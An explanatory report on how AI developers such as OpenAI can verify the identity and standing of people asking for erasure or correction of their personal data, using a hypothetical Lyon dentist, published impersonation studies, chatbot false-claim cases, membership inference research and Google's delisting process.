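If a ChatGPT user in Lyon asks OpenAI to delete her account while she is logged in, then under the French regulator's reasoning OpenAI may not demand an identity document unless there is a specific sign of trouble, such as a report that someone has stolen her password. California's rules would lead to much the same result. They let a business verify the user of a password-protected account through the normal login, but require the user to authenticate again before the business deletes anything.

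If she has lost access to the account, OpenAI has more reason to doubt her identity, but it could still check its records by confirming a phone number or asking when she opened the account. Mantelero mentions an Estonian decision that describes questions about registration dates and previous nicknames as alternatives to an identity document. OpenAI would find it hard to defend demanding a passport before trying checks like these.

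The dentist has no login, and OpenAI has no old phone number on file for her. Anyone can open an email account in her name and find her practice's address online. OpenAI could reasonably argue that nearly every request from a stranger raises similar doubt about identity, which justifies a standard demand for proof. The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection gives this argument some support. It said that companies normally decide whether there is doubt based on what the requester provides, especially when they know little about the person, and that they may have standard verification procedures.

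This argument may establish reasonable doubt, but not that a government ID is necessary. OpenAI presumably has no verified photograph or date of birth to compare with the dentist's passport, and the passport wouldn't rule out a colleague with the same name. OpenAI could write to her through her practice's published contact details, which would connect the requester to the right dentist without a passport.

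The risk also depends on what the requester wants removed. If someone impersonating a dentist persuades OpenAI to remove a false claim about a suspension, the real dentist is probably better off. OpenAI would have more reason to demand stronger proof for a request to block her name entirely.

OpenAI would still need some check if the dentist used her right to object. Her objection would depend on her particular situation, and OpenAI has to be able to connect that situation to the person in the answer, though it could do so without a passport. A person can object to direct marketing without giving a reason, so a company handling that kind of objection has little need to know who they are.

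California's matching rule would work poorly for the dentist, even after the state's deletion right expands in 2027. A developer might know her only from web pages, and an impostor could copy two or three matching details from those pages. If a business has no reasonable way to verify someone, the regulations require it to say so and explain why. She could therefore avoid sending her passport but still be unable to get anything deleted.

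Requiring government ID from every stranger would probably fail under the GDPR, at least for requests to remove a single false claim. OpenAI's instructions are less strict because they allow "alternative proof", and whether they comply depends on what OpenAI accepts. If a dentist can reply from her practice's email address, the requirement is much easier to defend than if she must send another official document. OpenAI could still ask for ID when it had a specific reason to doubt a request. If two people wrote in claiming to be the same dentist, one asking OpenAI to block her name and the other asking it not to, it would have good grounds to ask both for more proof.

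## Methods of proving identity and how impostors defeat them

An identity check compares something the requester supplies with something the company already knows or has reason to trust. OpenAI can check a ChatGPT user's password against its own records, but when the dentist in Lyon sends a passport scan, it has no record of her and has to trust the scan. Researchers who posed as other people found that many companies trust evidence they can't check.

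### Fake requests to real companies

For *GDPArrrrr* (Pavur and Knerr, 2019), James Pavur, then a doctoral researcher at Oxford, sent access requests to about 150 organisations in the name of Casey Knerr, his fiancée and co-author, who had agreed to be the target. Pavur and Knerr deliberately simulated a weak attacker. Pavur started with details a stranger could find or guess, such as her phone number, wrote from an email account he had opened in her name, and forged no documents.

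He wrote his letter to take advantage of the GDPR's one-month deadline. He asked for far more data than he needed and hinted that the sender knew about a security breach. He offered identity documents only through a secure online portal, which many companies don't have.

According to ITPro's *Researcher exploits GDPR rules to uncover partner's data* (2019), 83 organisations said they held data about Knerr. About a quarter of them sent it to Pavur without verifying who he was. Another 15 percent asked for evidence that an impostor could easily steal or forge, such as a signed statement. About 40 percent asked for proof he could not provide, most often a login or an email from the address on file.

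Pavur obtained Knerr's US Social Security number, ten digits of her payment card number and several years of her rail journeys. The BBC's *Black Hat* reports that he also obtained the results of a criminal activity check. A security firm that Knerr had never heard of sent him passwords from old leaks, and they still worked on at least ten of her accounts, including an online banking service.

Mid-sized companies and non-profits made about 70 percent of the mistakes, while the largest companies tended to do well. The sample was small, so this is only weak evidence that Google would make fewer mistakes than an AI start-up with 200 employees.

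Di Martino, Robyns and colleagues (2019), in *Personal Information Leakage by Abusing the GDPR "Right of Access"*, forged documents. They posed as two of their co-authors and wrote to 55 organisations, most of them popular in Belgium. Fifteen disclosed personal data, including four of the five financial organisations. Some of the data was very sensitive, such as financial transactions and GPS records of a target's movements.

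The researchers told the 15 organisations how to fix the problem. *Revisiting Identification Issues in GDPR ‘Right Of Access’ Policies* (Di Martino, Meers and colleagues, 2022) describes a follow-up two years later, in which the team posed as five consenting university employees and wrote to 40 of the original organisations. Seventeen disclosed data. Eight of those had also failed in 2019, so the warning had little effect.

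The attack changed between the two studies, so the increase from 15 to 17 doesn't prove that practice got worse. In the second study, the researchers sent registered letters claiming that the target's usual email address no longer worked with the company, and some employees may have found a letter more convincing. Another study, *GDPiRated* (2019), also tried false requests by post and describes them as a way to steal data online and offline.

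More recent work on data brokers has looked mainly at the obstacles facing requesters. In *Let My Data Go*, van Kempen, Tsudik and colleagues (2026) sent deletion and opt-out requests to brokers registered in California, using invented people to avoid affecting anyone real. Many brokers failed to reply, and some demanded intrusive identity checks even for opt-outs, where California forbids such checks. Because invented people have no records to delete, the study couldn't show whether an impostor can get a real person's data deleted.

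### Would the same tricks work for erasure?

In the impersonation experiments, the experimenters requested copies of data, and such requests are less common than deletion requests, at least among data brokers. Van Kempen and colleagues report that brokers registered in California received 58 million deletion requests and 4 million access requests in 2024.

A few companies deleted or changed data by accident or at an impostor's request. In Pavur's test, 3 percent of the organisations holding Knerr's data misread his letter as a deletion request and removed her account without further checks. A financial company in the 2019 Belgian study wouldn't send data to the impostor's email address, but when the impostor asked it to remove the target's phone number and change an education record, it confirmed both changes. In the repeat study, a retailer deleted a target's data without being asked to,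 after a dispute about whether the researchers' letter had arrived.

These cases show that impostors can cause deletions, but they don't give a success rate for impostors who set out to do so. The rate might be higher than for access requests, because an employee may see less danger in deleting a file than in sending it to a stranger. It might be lower at a company that wants to keep its customers. Measuring it would require an experiment with consenting targets and accounts they are willing to lose.

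### What each method tells the company

| Method | The requester supplies | The company learns | Cost to an honest requester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account login | A password, sometimes with a second code | The requester controls the account | Very low, unless locked out |
| Reply from a known email address | A code that the company sent to the address on file | The requester can read that inbox | Low, unless they have lost the address |
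| Known details | An invoice number, say, or the date they opened the account | The requester knows facts in its records | A search through old papers |
| Signed declaration | A signature or a ticked box | The requester is willing to make the claim | Almost none |
| ID copy | A scan, either complete or redacted | Whatever the image shows | Gives away personal details that criminals can reuse |
| Selfie match | An ID scan and a live photo | The face resembles the one on the document | Gives away facial data as well |
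| Qualified electronic signature | A request signed with a personal digital certificate | The certificate's holder signed it | Often a fee, and many people don't have one |
| Digital identity wallet | Selected facts from a state-issued credential | The state vouches for those facts | Needs a suitable phone and a country that offers the wallet |

### Logins, inboxes and shared secrets

Requiring a login worked best in the experiments. In the 2019 Belgian study, 14 organisations handled access requests only through their websites after a login, and none disclosed anything. However, the researchers didn't try to steal passwords. An ex-partner who knows the victim's password or picks up her unlocked laptop would pass this check.

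A login also offers little protection if staff will waive it. Pavur told a large gaming company that he had forgotten the password, and it sent him the data anyway. In the repeat study, an organisation asked the impostor to log in, so the researchers tried to cancel the request. The organisation replied that the data was ready and offered to send it, and the researchers accepted.

If the requester can't log in, the company can send a code to the email address on file and ask for it back. It shouldn't rely only on where a request appears to come from, because senders can fake that, and even a crude fake can work. When Di Martino and colleagues wrote to five organisations from addresses that matched the target's except for the provider, all five replied to the impostor.

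The code also has to go to the old address. In 2019, five organisations insisted on using the target's original inbox, but in the repeat study the story about undelivered emails persuaded all five to use the new one. Honest people often lose access to old inboxes, so refusing every such request would turn many of them away. A company could instead write to both addresses and wait a few days for someone to object.

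Some forms ask requesters to click an emailed link to confirm the address they just entered. *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* (2025) found that 77 percent of the data brokers' forms built with OneTrust, a privacy software product, did this. Unless the company compares the address with its records, an impostor can enter their own address and click the link.

A phone call to a number on file works much like an emailed code. Only two of the 55 organisations in the first Belgian study tried it. A call is weak against someone who shares the victim's home. One company told Di Martino and colleagues that one spouse in a divorce had used the access process to try to get the other's personal information.

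That case also shows the weakness of matching known details. A former spouse may well know what someone last bought, when she opened an account and which card she used. A stranger can sometimes learn such facts from another company, as Pavur did when he used information from his first 75 letters to strengthen the next 75. For a ChatGPT account, asking for the month of the first payment would be better than asking for a birthday, though many honest users would have to look it up.

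Details can also be too weak as proof to help either a real requester or an impostor. Van Kempen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers offered only an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, as proof of identity, and every company refused.

A signed declaration adds little against a determined impostor. According to *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance*, many brokers make people tick a box to declare, under penalty of perjury, that the request concerns their own data. This might deter a nosy colleague in California but is unlikely to deter a fraudster abroad. Notarisation would make the declaration stronger, but California doesn't let a business require it unless the business pays for it.

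### Document scans and selfies

A passport's physical security features make it hard to forge, but most of them disappear in a scan. Di Martino and colleagues took an image of a genuine identity card and replaced the name, birth date and photograph, using details from the target's social media. Of the 13 organisations that asked for an ID scan, seven accepted the altered one. The other six also required something the researchers couldn't fake.

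Companies often can't verify the identity documents they request. One with more than nine million customers told researchers in 2021 that it still asked for a copy of an ID card but had no tools to check it. Other companies don't insist on the document. A British rail operator asked Pavur for a copy of a passport, then accepted a postmarked envelope instead.

Eleven of the 13 organisations told people to cover sensitive details such as the card number, which protects honest requesters but also makes forgery easier, because the forger doesn't have to invent those details. In a decision published by a regulator and hosted by the EDPB (2025), a company argued that it couldn't ask for only part of a document without affecting its authenticity. That argument has some merit, but a full card number is useful only if the company can check it against an official register. Most companies can't, so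 when they ask for the full number, they collect more data without learning much more about the requester.

The Belgian regulator suggested that people write the company's name and the date across the copy of their ID. This makes a stolen scan harder to reuse directly, but a thief can still copy the details onto a clean image. Two companies told the researchers that the regulator had once recommended asking for ID copies and later dropped the advice.

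*Can Authoritative Governments Abuse the Right to Access?* (2022) points out that a state can impersonate someone with genuine documents that it issues itself. A government that wanted a dissident's chat history could issue a passport that would pass inspection. Requiring a login would protect the dissident better.

A selfie match compares the requester's face with the photograph on the document. It stops someone using a passport they found, unless they look like its owner. It doesn't stop someone who puts their own photograph on a forged card in another person's name, because the face and the card will match. To catch that, the company would need a trustworthy picture of the real person from another source, possibly their workplace's website. If the company accepts an ordinary photo instead of a live one, an impostor may be able to buy a picture of the document's owner. *Personhood credentials*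 (2024) cites a 2018 report on a black market in selfies of people holding their passports.

### Whitebridge and the fear of AI forgeries

Generative AI makes forgery easier, since a forger no longer needs skill with image-editing software. Still, the Belgian researchers fooled companies with ordinary software years before these tools were common. A company that can't spot an edited scan was already vulnerable to forgeries, and AI mainly increases how many it may receive. AI could make more difference to selfie checks, which rely on the difficulty of faking a live face.

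Whitebridge.ai, a Lithuanian company that sells reports on people's online presence, rejected ID copies, citing AI forgery. It compiles the reports from scraped data and AI-generated text. noyb's *Whitebridge.ai* (2025) describes two people who discovered that anyone could buy a report about them. They asked for their data and received none. noyb, which represents them, then bought the reports and found false warnings about "sexual nudity" and "dangerous political content".

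When the two asked Whitebridge to correct the reports, the company demanded a qualified electronic signature, which has the same legal effect in the EU as a handwritten one. In February 2025, one of the two answered that she didn't have one and had already sent a copy of her ID. The company replied in March that AI made it increasingly easy to produce "highly convincing forged documents".

A qualified signature is much stronger evidence than a scan. A certified provider checks a person's identity before issuing the certificate, and the cryptography shows whether anyone has changed the signed request. An impostor would have to deceive the provider or get hold of the victim's signing device and its code. But noyb says that most people in the EU don't have this kind of electronic ID, that it usually costs money and that many countries don't offer it.

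In September 2025, noyb complained about Whitebridge to the Lithuanian data protection authority. It argued that the GDPR requires reasonable doubt about a particular requester, and that the mere possibility of forgery doesn't create it. Otherwise a company could doubt everyone. noyb also pointed out that Whitebridge sold the same reports to anyone without checking who they were, so it can't have been very worried about disclosing them to the wrong person. According to noyb, others did send electronic signatures and still heard nothing further about their data.

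A Whitebridge spokesperson told The Record that the company takes data protection seriously and collects data only from publicly available sources. Neither point explains why someone should need a special signature to correct a false warning.

Whitebridge was right that a scan is poor evidence, but few people could provide the replacement it chose. The complaint concerns access and correction, but the same rule on identity checks also covers erasure. If OpenAI stopped accepting scans and demanded qualified signatures, the dentist would probably be stuck too.

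### The EU Digital Identity Wallet

Pavur and Knerr suggested that governments could verify people's identities and give companies a yes or no. The EU Digital Identity Wallet, a phone app, comes close to this. It stores digital versions of official documents and lets the user share only some of the facts in them, which is called selective disclosure.

Suppose the dentist wants to prove her name to OpenAI without revealing her birth date. The steps would be roughly as follows:

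1. The French state issues a credential to her wallet. It combines each fact about her with a random number, turns the result into a scrambled code and signs the list of codes.
2. She chooses to share her name. The wallet sends OpenAI her name, the random number that goes with it and the signed list.
3. OpenAI scrambles the name and number in the same way, checks that the resulting code is on the list and verifies the state's signature.
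4. The wallet also proves that it holds a secret key tied to the credential, so someone who copied an earlier exchange can't reuse it.

OpenAI can't work out the birth date because it doesn't have the random number for that entry. The dentist could prove where she lives in the same way, if her credential includes it. EU law also requires companies to register what data they intend to request from wallet users and forbids them from requesting more.

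This solves the problem of the forged scan, but a controlling partner who knows the phone's code could still use the wallet, and a verified name doesn't rule out another dentist with the same name. If the signed list stays the same, two companies could also compare their copies and learn that they had dealt with the same person. Wallets can avoid this by using a fresh credential each time.

The wallet isn't widely available yet. EU countries have until December 24, 2026 to offer one, but Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in September that only three had done so. Romania launched its ROWallet around that time, according to Liang's *Europe's digital ID wallets move from pilots to public rollout* (2026). On December 2, Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) reported a Latvian official's view that practically no country would meet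 the deadline. The European Commission is still working on certification requirements, so apps already available to download may not yet count as finished.

The Portugal News' *European Digital Identity Wallet set to launch in 2027* (2026) notes that the wallet is voluntary. Under EU law, companies may not disadvantage people who don't use it, so an AI developer would have to offer another method. The wallet must also offer free qualified signatures for private use. If that works, Whitebridge's demand would be less unreasonable for EU residents but would still exclude many people elsewhere.

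### Who fails the check, and who keeps the copy

Honest people can fail a document check. A dentist might practise under her married name while her identity card shows only her birth name. A woman who has left an abusive partner may not have taken her passport with her, and she may need her data deleted most urgently.

Companies can't easily count these people. One told Di Martino and colleagues that some requesters stop replying when it asks for credentials, and another said many requests end this way. As with OpenAI's denials, the records don't separate impostors from honest people.

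Some companies may not mind when people give up on their requests. Researchers at Stanford University (2026) reviewed the privacy policies of 522 data brokers and found that 64 percent made requests harder through confusing websites, multiple forms or excessive verification. The figure doesn't separate identity checks from the other obstacles. Data brokers also have an unusually strong motive to keep people's data, though AI developers that want training material share some of it.

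People who send a document must trust the company to keep it safe. The EDPB's guidelines recommend deleting an ID copy as soon as the check succeeds and keeping only a note that someone checked the card. California requires businesses to delete new information collected for verification as soon as practical, except what they need for their records of requests. Neither measure protects a copy that goes missing before the company deletes it. In the repeat Belgian study, the postal service lost a letter containing a simulated ID card and paid €39 in compensation.

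A breach can expose many more people. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord said an attack on a customer-service contractor might have exposed ID photos of about 70,000 users, who had sent them to appeal decisions about their age. If the dentist's passport scan leaked like this, an impostor could use it to pass the same check at another company.

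## Showing that the data is about the requester

Martin is the most common surname in France. Suppose the dentist in Lyon is called Claire Martin, and another dentist across town has the same name. Their passports wouldn't show which of them ChatGPT was describing, and it may not have been describing either, since chatbots sometimes make things up.

### Namesakes, mixtures and inventions

A chatbot can attach one person's history to another person's name. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac sued Google in February 2026 over an AI Overview, the summary that often appears above Google's search results. He said it falsely described him as a convicted sex offender. He believed the claims came from articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name, CKOM reported. MacIsaac ended the suit on July 29 (Powless, 2026, *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation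 lawsuit*).

If MacIsaac was right about the source, he had no standing to ask for the articles to be removed, because they were about someone else. He did have standing over the summary, which presented the convictions as his.

Sometimes there is no source. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. In its complaint on his behalf, noyb (2025) called the story completely false, but noted that ChatGPT had got his home town and the number of his sons right. The age gap between the boys was also close to the real one.

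OpenAI could search its training data for this crime and find nothing, because the crime never happened. If standing depended on a matching record, Holmen would have no standing. A better test is whether a reader would take the answer to be about him, as his neighbours in Trondheim would. This test fits the GDPR, which covers any information relating to an identifiable person, whether true or false.

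Correct details in an answer can help to identify its subject, but some are easy to guess. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) tested what OpenAI's GPT-4o produced about ordinary EU residents. For 11 of 50 features, including gender, hair colour and languages spoken, the model was right at least 60 percent of the time. A name alone strongly hints at some of these. An answer from ChatGPT describing Claire Martin as a woman who speaks French is therefore no evidence that it has data about this Claire Martin. The correct address of her practice would be much better evidence.

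### What a requester can send

Developers' forms ask for various combinations of prompts, chat links, screenshots and web addresses, and each has weaknesses.

A screenshot is easy to fake, because anyone can change the words on a web page in their own browser before taking it. Even an unedited screenshot may leave out earlier messages, such as one asking ChatGPT to write a crime story about a dentist called Claire Martin.

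A chat link is stronger evidence because the conversation is on the developer's servers, where the requester can't rewrite ChatGPT's answers. The reviewer can also read the earlier messages. But a user's saved instructions can influence an answer without appearing in the chat.

Sharing links also creates a privacy risk. *Claude-samtaler ble søkbare for alle* (Mehammer, July 2026) reported that people could find shared Claude conversations through web searches. Norway's data protection authority thought Anthropic should have foreseen this. If the dentist's patient shares a link to help her, he may expose whatever else he typed about his health and spread the false claim further. A private reporting button in the chat would avoid this, but the dentist would still need the patient to press it.

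The reviewer needs the exact prompt as well as the answer. The question "Why did the authorities suspend Dr Martin?" presupposes a suspension, and a chatbot may accept the premise. Staufer and Morehouse cite several studies in which even minor changes of wording strongly influenced a model's answers.

If ChatGPT searched the web, the address of a page it cited is often the most useful evidence. The page may include a photograph or registration number that shows which Claire Martin it is about. But a requester can't supply a source for something the model invented, so a developer shouldn't require one.

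Finally, the model's answer may have changed by the time anyone checks it. After Holmen's conversation, OpenAI released a model that could search the web, and noyb acknowledged that this might make the murder story less likely to recur. DLN News (2025) reported that further searches on his name produced other false stories but not that one. A reviewer who asked his question once might have concluded that he had fabricated his complaint.

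### Asking the question again

A fairer check is to ask neutral questions many times and count the answers. Staufer and Morehouse's audit offers a model for this. They tested each fact with up to five wordings, and they compared famous people with people who didn't exist. A simple version for the dentist would go as follows:

1. Write five questions that a stranger might ask, such as "Who is Claire Martin, the dentist in Lyon?" None of them should mention discipline or a suspension.
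2. Ask each question eight times, in a new chat each time, with memory and saved instructions switched off. Do this once with web search off and once with it on.
3. Repeat everything with invented names in place of hers.
4. For each answer, record whether it mentions a suspension, which dental practice it names and which pages it cites.

Suppose the results are these:

| Name in the question | Web search | Answers | Answers that mention a suspension |
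|---|---|---|---|
| Claire Martin | Off | 40 | 6 |
| Invented dentists | Off | 40 | 5 |
| Claire Martin | On | 40 | 14 |
| Invented dentists | On | 40 | 0 |

With web search off, ChatGPT mentions a suspension about as often for dentists who don't exist as for Claire Martin, so those six answers are probably made up rather than drawn from training data about her. They could still damage her reputation, so she can ask OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from giving them.

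The suspension appears in 14 answers with web search on and in none with it off, which suggests that the claim comes from a web page. Suppose 11 of the 14 answers name the requester's practice, two name the other Claire Martin's and one names neither. All 14 cite the same disciplinary notice, which is about the other dentist. The requester has standing over the 11 answers that link the suspension to her practice. She can't demand the removal of the notice or of the two answers that correctly describe the other dentist. The remaining answer could be about either woman, and a patient might easily think it is about the requester.

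Failure to reproduce a claim is weaker evidence against the requester than it looks. If a claim appears in a quarter of answers, a company that asks once and refuses whenever the claim doesn't appear would turn away 75 percent of honest requesters. If the claim appears in 5 percent of answers, a reviewer who asks 40 times will still miss it about 13 percent of the time, assuming the answers are independent. When a chat link shows that ChatGPT produced the claim after a neutral question, OpenAI shouldn't reject the request on the grounds that the claim didn't come up again.

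OpenAI should do this work itself. Software could run all 160 prompts in minutes, while the dentist would need an evening, and her list of results would be as easy to fake as a screenshot. OpenAI could also rerun the prompts afterwards to check whether its fix had worked.

### What the developer can search for

To leave someone's data out of future training, a developer has to find it first.

The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes how OpenAI searched for one person's data. In June 2023, that person had asked the company for a copy of all the personal data it had used to train its models, and then complained through the Dutch regulator. In November 2024, OpenAI explained that it had no index linking its training data to particular people. It could search for a verified identifier such as an email address, but this wouldn't find every incidental mention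 of the person.

OpenAI found no instance of the complainant's email address. It promised to filter their verified personal data out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account. The Irish regulator closed the case after hearing nothing more from the complainant, so it never checked what OpenAI had told it.

Searching for an email address largely avoids namesakes, because an address usually belongs to one person. But most news articles and patient reviews about a dentist named Claire Martin won't include her email address. Searching for her name would find more of those pages, along with pages about other Claire Martins in France.

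A language model may not sort the results reliably either. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) showed that language models can fail to recognise that a word is a person's name when the text is ambiguous, and deciding which Claire Martin a page refers to is harder.

URLs from the dentist would narrow the search. But if OpenAI finds no page under the address she sends, its corpus might still contain the same text under another address, because websites copy one another.

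A developer can also test what a model associates with a name. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, describes a method based on negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is lower when a model considers a piece of text more probable. The method gives each claim a score:

score = [NLL(generic person) − NLL(named person)] − α × average of [NLL(generic person) − NLL(similar name)]

The first bracket measures how much more probable the claim becomes when the sentence is about "Claire Martin" instead of "this person". The rest subtracts the average effect of similar names, weighted by α.

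For example, suppose the NLL of a claim about a suspension is 9 for "this person", 6 for Claire Martin and 6.5 on average for similar names. With α set to 1, the score is (9 − 6) − (9 − 6.5), or 0.5. Most of the apparent connection to her disappears once the test accounts for similar names. The method then ranks the claim against alternatives and treats the association as learned only if the claim comes first.

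Staufer used this method to test 15 models on facts about 200 people. The models had memorised more about people with a larger web presence, and larger models had memorised more. A developer could adapt the test by replacing the facts with the disputed claim.

Two people with the same name would get the same scores, but the tester can add up to four other facts, such as a birthplace or an occupation, to make clear which one they mean. Even then, the test can only show that the model connects a claim with a description, so a reviewer still has to decide whether the description fits the requester.

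### Membership inference

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a particular example was in a model's training data. It is rarely accurate enough for someone to prove that a large language model learned from a particular page about them.

The simplest test of whether a model was trained on a page averages the probabilities the model assigns to the page's words. A high average suggests training, but plain, predictable writing gets a high average anyway. A better test subtracts the average that a reference model gives the same page, ideally an identical model trained without it.

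Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, tested this under unusually good conditions. They repeated a late stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model whose training data is public. They first matched 7,814 pairs of documents by type and difficulty, then randomly chose one document from each pair to add to the training data. The original model, trained without these additions, was the reference.

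Training left a trace on average, but individual documents varied a lot. Among 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model, the document added to the training data became more probable relative to its partner in 85.4 percent of cases. When Banaei and colleagues set the test to wrongly flag 1 percent of documents that weren't in the training data, it caught only 3.8 percent of those that were. A refined version caught 8.8 percent. Without a reference model, no method caught more than 1.6 percent, compared with 1 percent for random guessing.

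Suppose 100,000 people each submit a page, and 200 of the pages were in the training data. The 3.8 percent version of the test would correctly flag about eight of those 200 pages, miss the rest, and wrongly flag 998 others.

The test works better in some conditions. When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each type of document, it detected 52 percent of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. For scientific papers, the detection rate rose from 6 percent after one appearance in the training data to 41 percent after four and 79 percent after eight. These figures are rough because each level of repetition had only about 100 pairs. They suggest that the test might detect a widely copied news story, but not a page that appeared once on a local website.

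The test is also much more informative about a collection than about one document. An 80 percent chance of detecting that a collection had been used required 13 matched pairs with the ideal reference model, and 87 with an earlier public version of the model as the reference. A newspaper with thousands of articles might be able to supply that many pairs, but a dentist with three web pages about her couldn't.

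Similar documents can mislead the test as well. Scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues never added to the training data also became more probable, apparently because the model had trained on other papers. This increase was larger than the further increase from adding a particular paper. So a disciplinary notice about one dentist might look like training data because the model had trained on notices about other dentists.

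OLMo 2 1B is much smaller than the models behind commercial chatbots, and it isn't obvious how the results would change with size. Staufer found that larger models memorised more facts about people. But *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the signal from individual examples weakens when larger models train on more data with fewer repetitions. *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) adds that text from inside and outside the training data overlaps so much that the signal is hard to isolate.

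A developer that has kept its training corpus doesn't need membership inference, because it can look for the page directly. The test might give some information to a company that built its product on someone else's model and never had the corpus. But no developer should expect a requester to run it, because the requester would need detailed probabilities from the model and a good reference model, and would still usually get no useful answer. Even a correct result would only show that the page was in the training data, not which Claire Martin it was about.

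### When the only fix is to block the name

Once OpenAI knows whom an answer is about, it needs a remedy that affects only that person's data, which it has not always had. In April 2024, noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority that OpenAI could block a public figure's name but not correct one fact about him. noyb didn't name the man, but its founder, Max Schrems, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant.

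ChatGPT repeatedly got a man's date of birth wrong. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date and said a filter would block all information about him. noyb also complained that OpenAI hadn't disclosed what data it held about him or where the data came from.

Neither of noyb's complaints has led to a decision. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, a log of the Schrems case, records that the Austrian authority concluded in September 2024 that it was not solely responsible for the case. In January 2025, the Irish Data Protection Commission passed the case to a complaint-handling unit. noyb's *Artificial Intelligence*, a list of its cases, still showed the complaint as pending in October 2026, two and a half years after noyb filed it.

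noyb filed Holmen's complaint in Norway in March 2025. It asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and adjust the model so that it gave accurate results about him. It also argued that Norway should handle the case because OpenAI's Dublin office was mainly a sales operation and didn't control the model. That argument seems to have failed, since by June 2025 the Irish regulator was in charge. In November 2026, noyb still listed the case as pending.

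In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT was blocking certain names. It stopped with an error whenever it was about to produce the name David Mayer. Willison (2024) noted that the same thing happened with Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Several of them had complained about false claims by ChatGPT. A report in the AI Incident Database attributed the errors to a hard-coded output filter.

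The filter didn't distinguish between people with the same name. 404 Media found that typing "David Mayer" anywhere in a prompt ended the chat, even mid-conversation. A lawyer who pasted in a contract signed by another David Mayer would have had the same problem. When one user changed their name in the app to David Mayer, ChatGPT refused to acknowledge the new name, according to Futurism's *Blame John Mayer*.

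Nobody outside OpenAI could be sure which David Mayer the block was meant for. Futurism mentions a theory that it concerned a Chechen ISIS member who had used the name as an alias, while *Ghosted by ChatGPT* (Turley, 2024) identifies the blocked person as a professor. OpenAI lifted the block in less than a day, but ZME Science reported that other names still triggered errors.

The blocks also hid true information. Turley, a law professor, complained that people who tried to research him with ChatGPT had been getting an error message for more than a year. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a bribery scandal. About a month later, a commenter on the technology site Techdirt noticed that Hood's name no longer worked in ChatGPT. Hood had helped to expose the bribery, so the block hid the true story along with the false one.

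The filter caused this damage without removing anything from the model. Willison noted that it affected only the consumer versions of ChatGPT. Outside developers using OpenAI's models through its API could still get answers about all six names, so a false claim could still appear in another company's product.

Blocking the name "Claire Martin" would affect both dentists and hide the other woman's real suspension from her patients. Before OpenAI blocks any name, it should at least find out how many people share it. In this case, it would do better to block only answers that connect a suspension with the requester's practice. OpenAI hasn't said whether its current filters can do this.

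## How search engines decide removal requests

Search engines can delist a page, which is a narrower remedy than blocking a name. When Google delists a page, it stops showing it in searches for a particular person's name, but the page stays online and other searches can still find it. Google has made these decisions since 2014 and has published a lot about them. OpenAI's criteria for removing personal data from ChatGPT's answers are much like Google's, so Google's record is the best guide to how such criteria work in practice.

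### One request, from web form to complaint

Suppose that two years ago a news site in Lyon reported a dentist's suspension and named Claire Martin's practice by mistake. The article is now the top result for her name. The editor ignores her emails, so she asks Google to remove the result.

She starts with a web form. Google's *Right to be forgotten overview* tells her to include the article's URL, the name that people search for, an email address, and an explanation of how the article relates to her and why Google should delist it. The overview doesn't list an identity document. *Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten* (Bertram, Bursztein and colleagues, 2019), a study by Google employees, says that the company required one at the time, though it didn't have to be a government ID.

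Google's software first separates straightforward requests, which it may decide automatically, from those that need a human reviewer, according to the company's *European privacy requests Search removals FAQs*. Difficult cases go to senior staff and lawyers. In 2019, Google used no automation in these decisions, and in its overview it still tells people that professional reviewers will look at their requests manually.

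Google then works through four checks, which look like this for Claire Martin:

1. Does the request contain enough information? A link to the news site's home page would fail.
2. Does she have a connection to a European country? She lives in France.
3. Does the article appear in a search for her name, and does her name appear in it? Both are true here.
4. Is the information inadequate, irrelevant, no longer relevant or excessive, and does the public have an interest in finding it through her name?

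Only the fourth check requires much judgement. Google may email her for more information and will wait for an answer before continuing. She would be wise to send the professional register's letter confirming she was never suspended, because a reviewer can't tell from the article that it names the wrong practice.

Google then emails her its decision, with a brief explanation if it refuses. Bertram and colleagues found that the median wait was 85 days in the system's first two months, because reviewers were still working out what counted as irrelevant or excessive. From 2017 the median was six days. If Google refuses her request, she can complain to the CNIL or go to court.

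If Google agrees, the article will no longer appear when people in France search for "Claire Martin", though it will still appear when they search for "Lyon dentist suspended". Even this remedy doesn't distinguish between people with the same name, so patients of the Claire Martin who was suspended will find it harder to learn about her suspension.

### What the EU's highest court requires

The right to delisting comes from *Google Spain*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in May 2014. In 2010, Mario Costeja González, a Spanish citizen, had asked a newspaper and Google to remove old information about the seizure of his house. He had long since settled the matter, as Aphaia's *EDPB guidelines on the criteria of the Right to be Forgotten* recounts. The Court held that Google was responsible for its own use of his data, separately from the newspaper. Google could therefore be required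 to remove a link from the results of a search for his name, even if the newspaper had published the page lawfully and kept it online.

The Court singled out name searches because their results give anyone a more or less detailed profile of a person. It said a person's privacy generally outweighs the curiosity of internet users, though the balance can change if the person has a role in public life.

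In *GC and Others* (2019), the Court dealt with sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or politics, and with criminal records. The GDPR largely forbids companies to process such data, but obeying this rule in advance would require a search engine to check the whole web. The Court held that the rule applies only once someone makes a request. The search engine must then decide whether the link is strictly necessary for other people's freedom of information. Google now uses the words "strictly necessary" in its criteria for criminal convictions.

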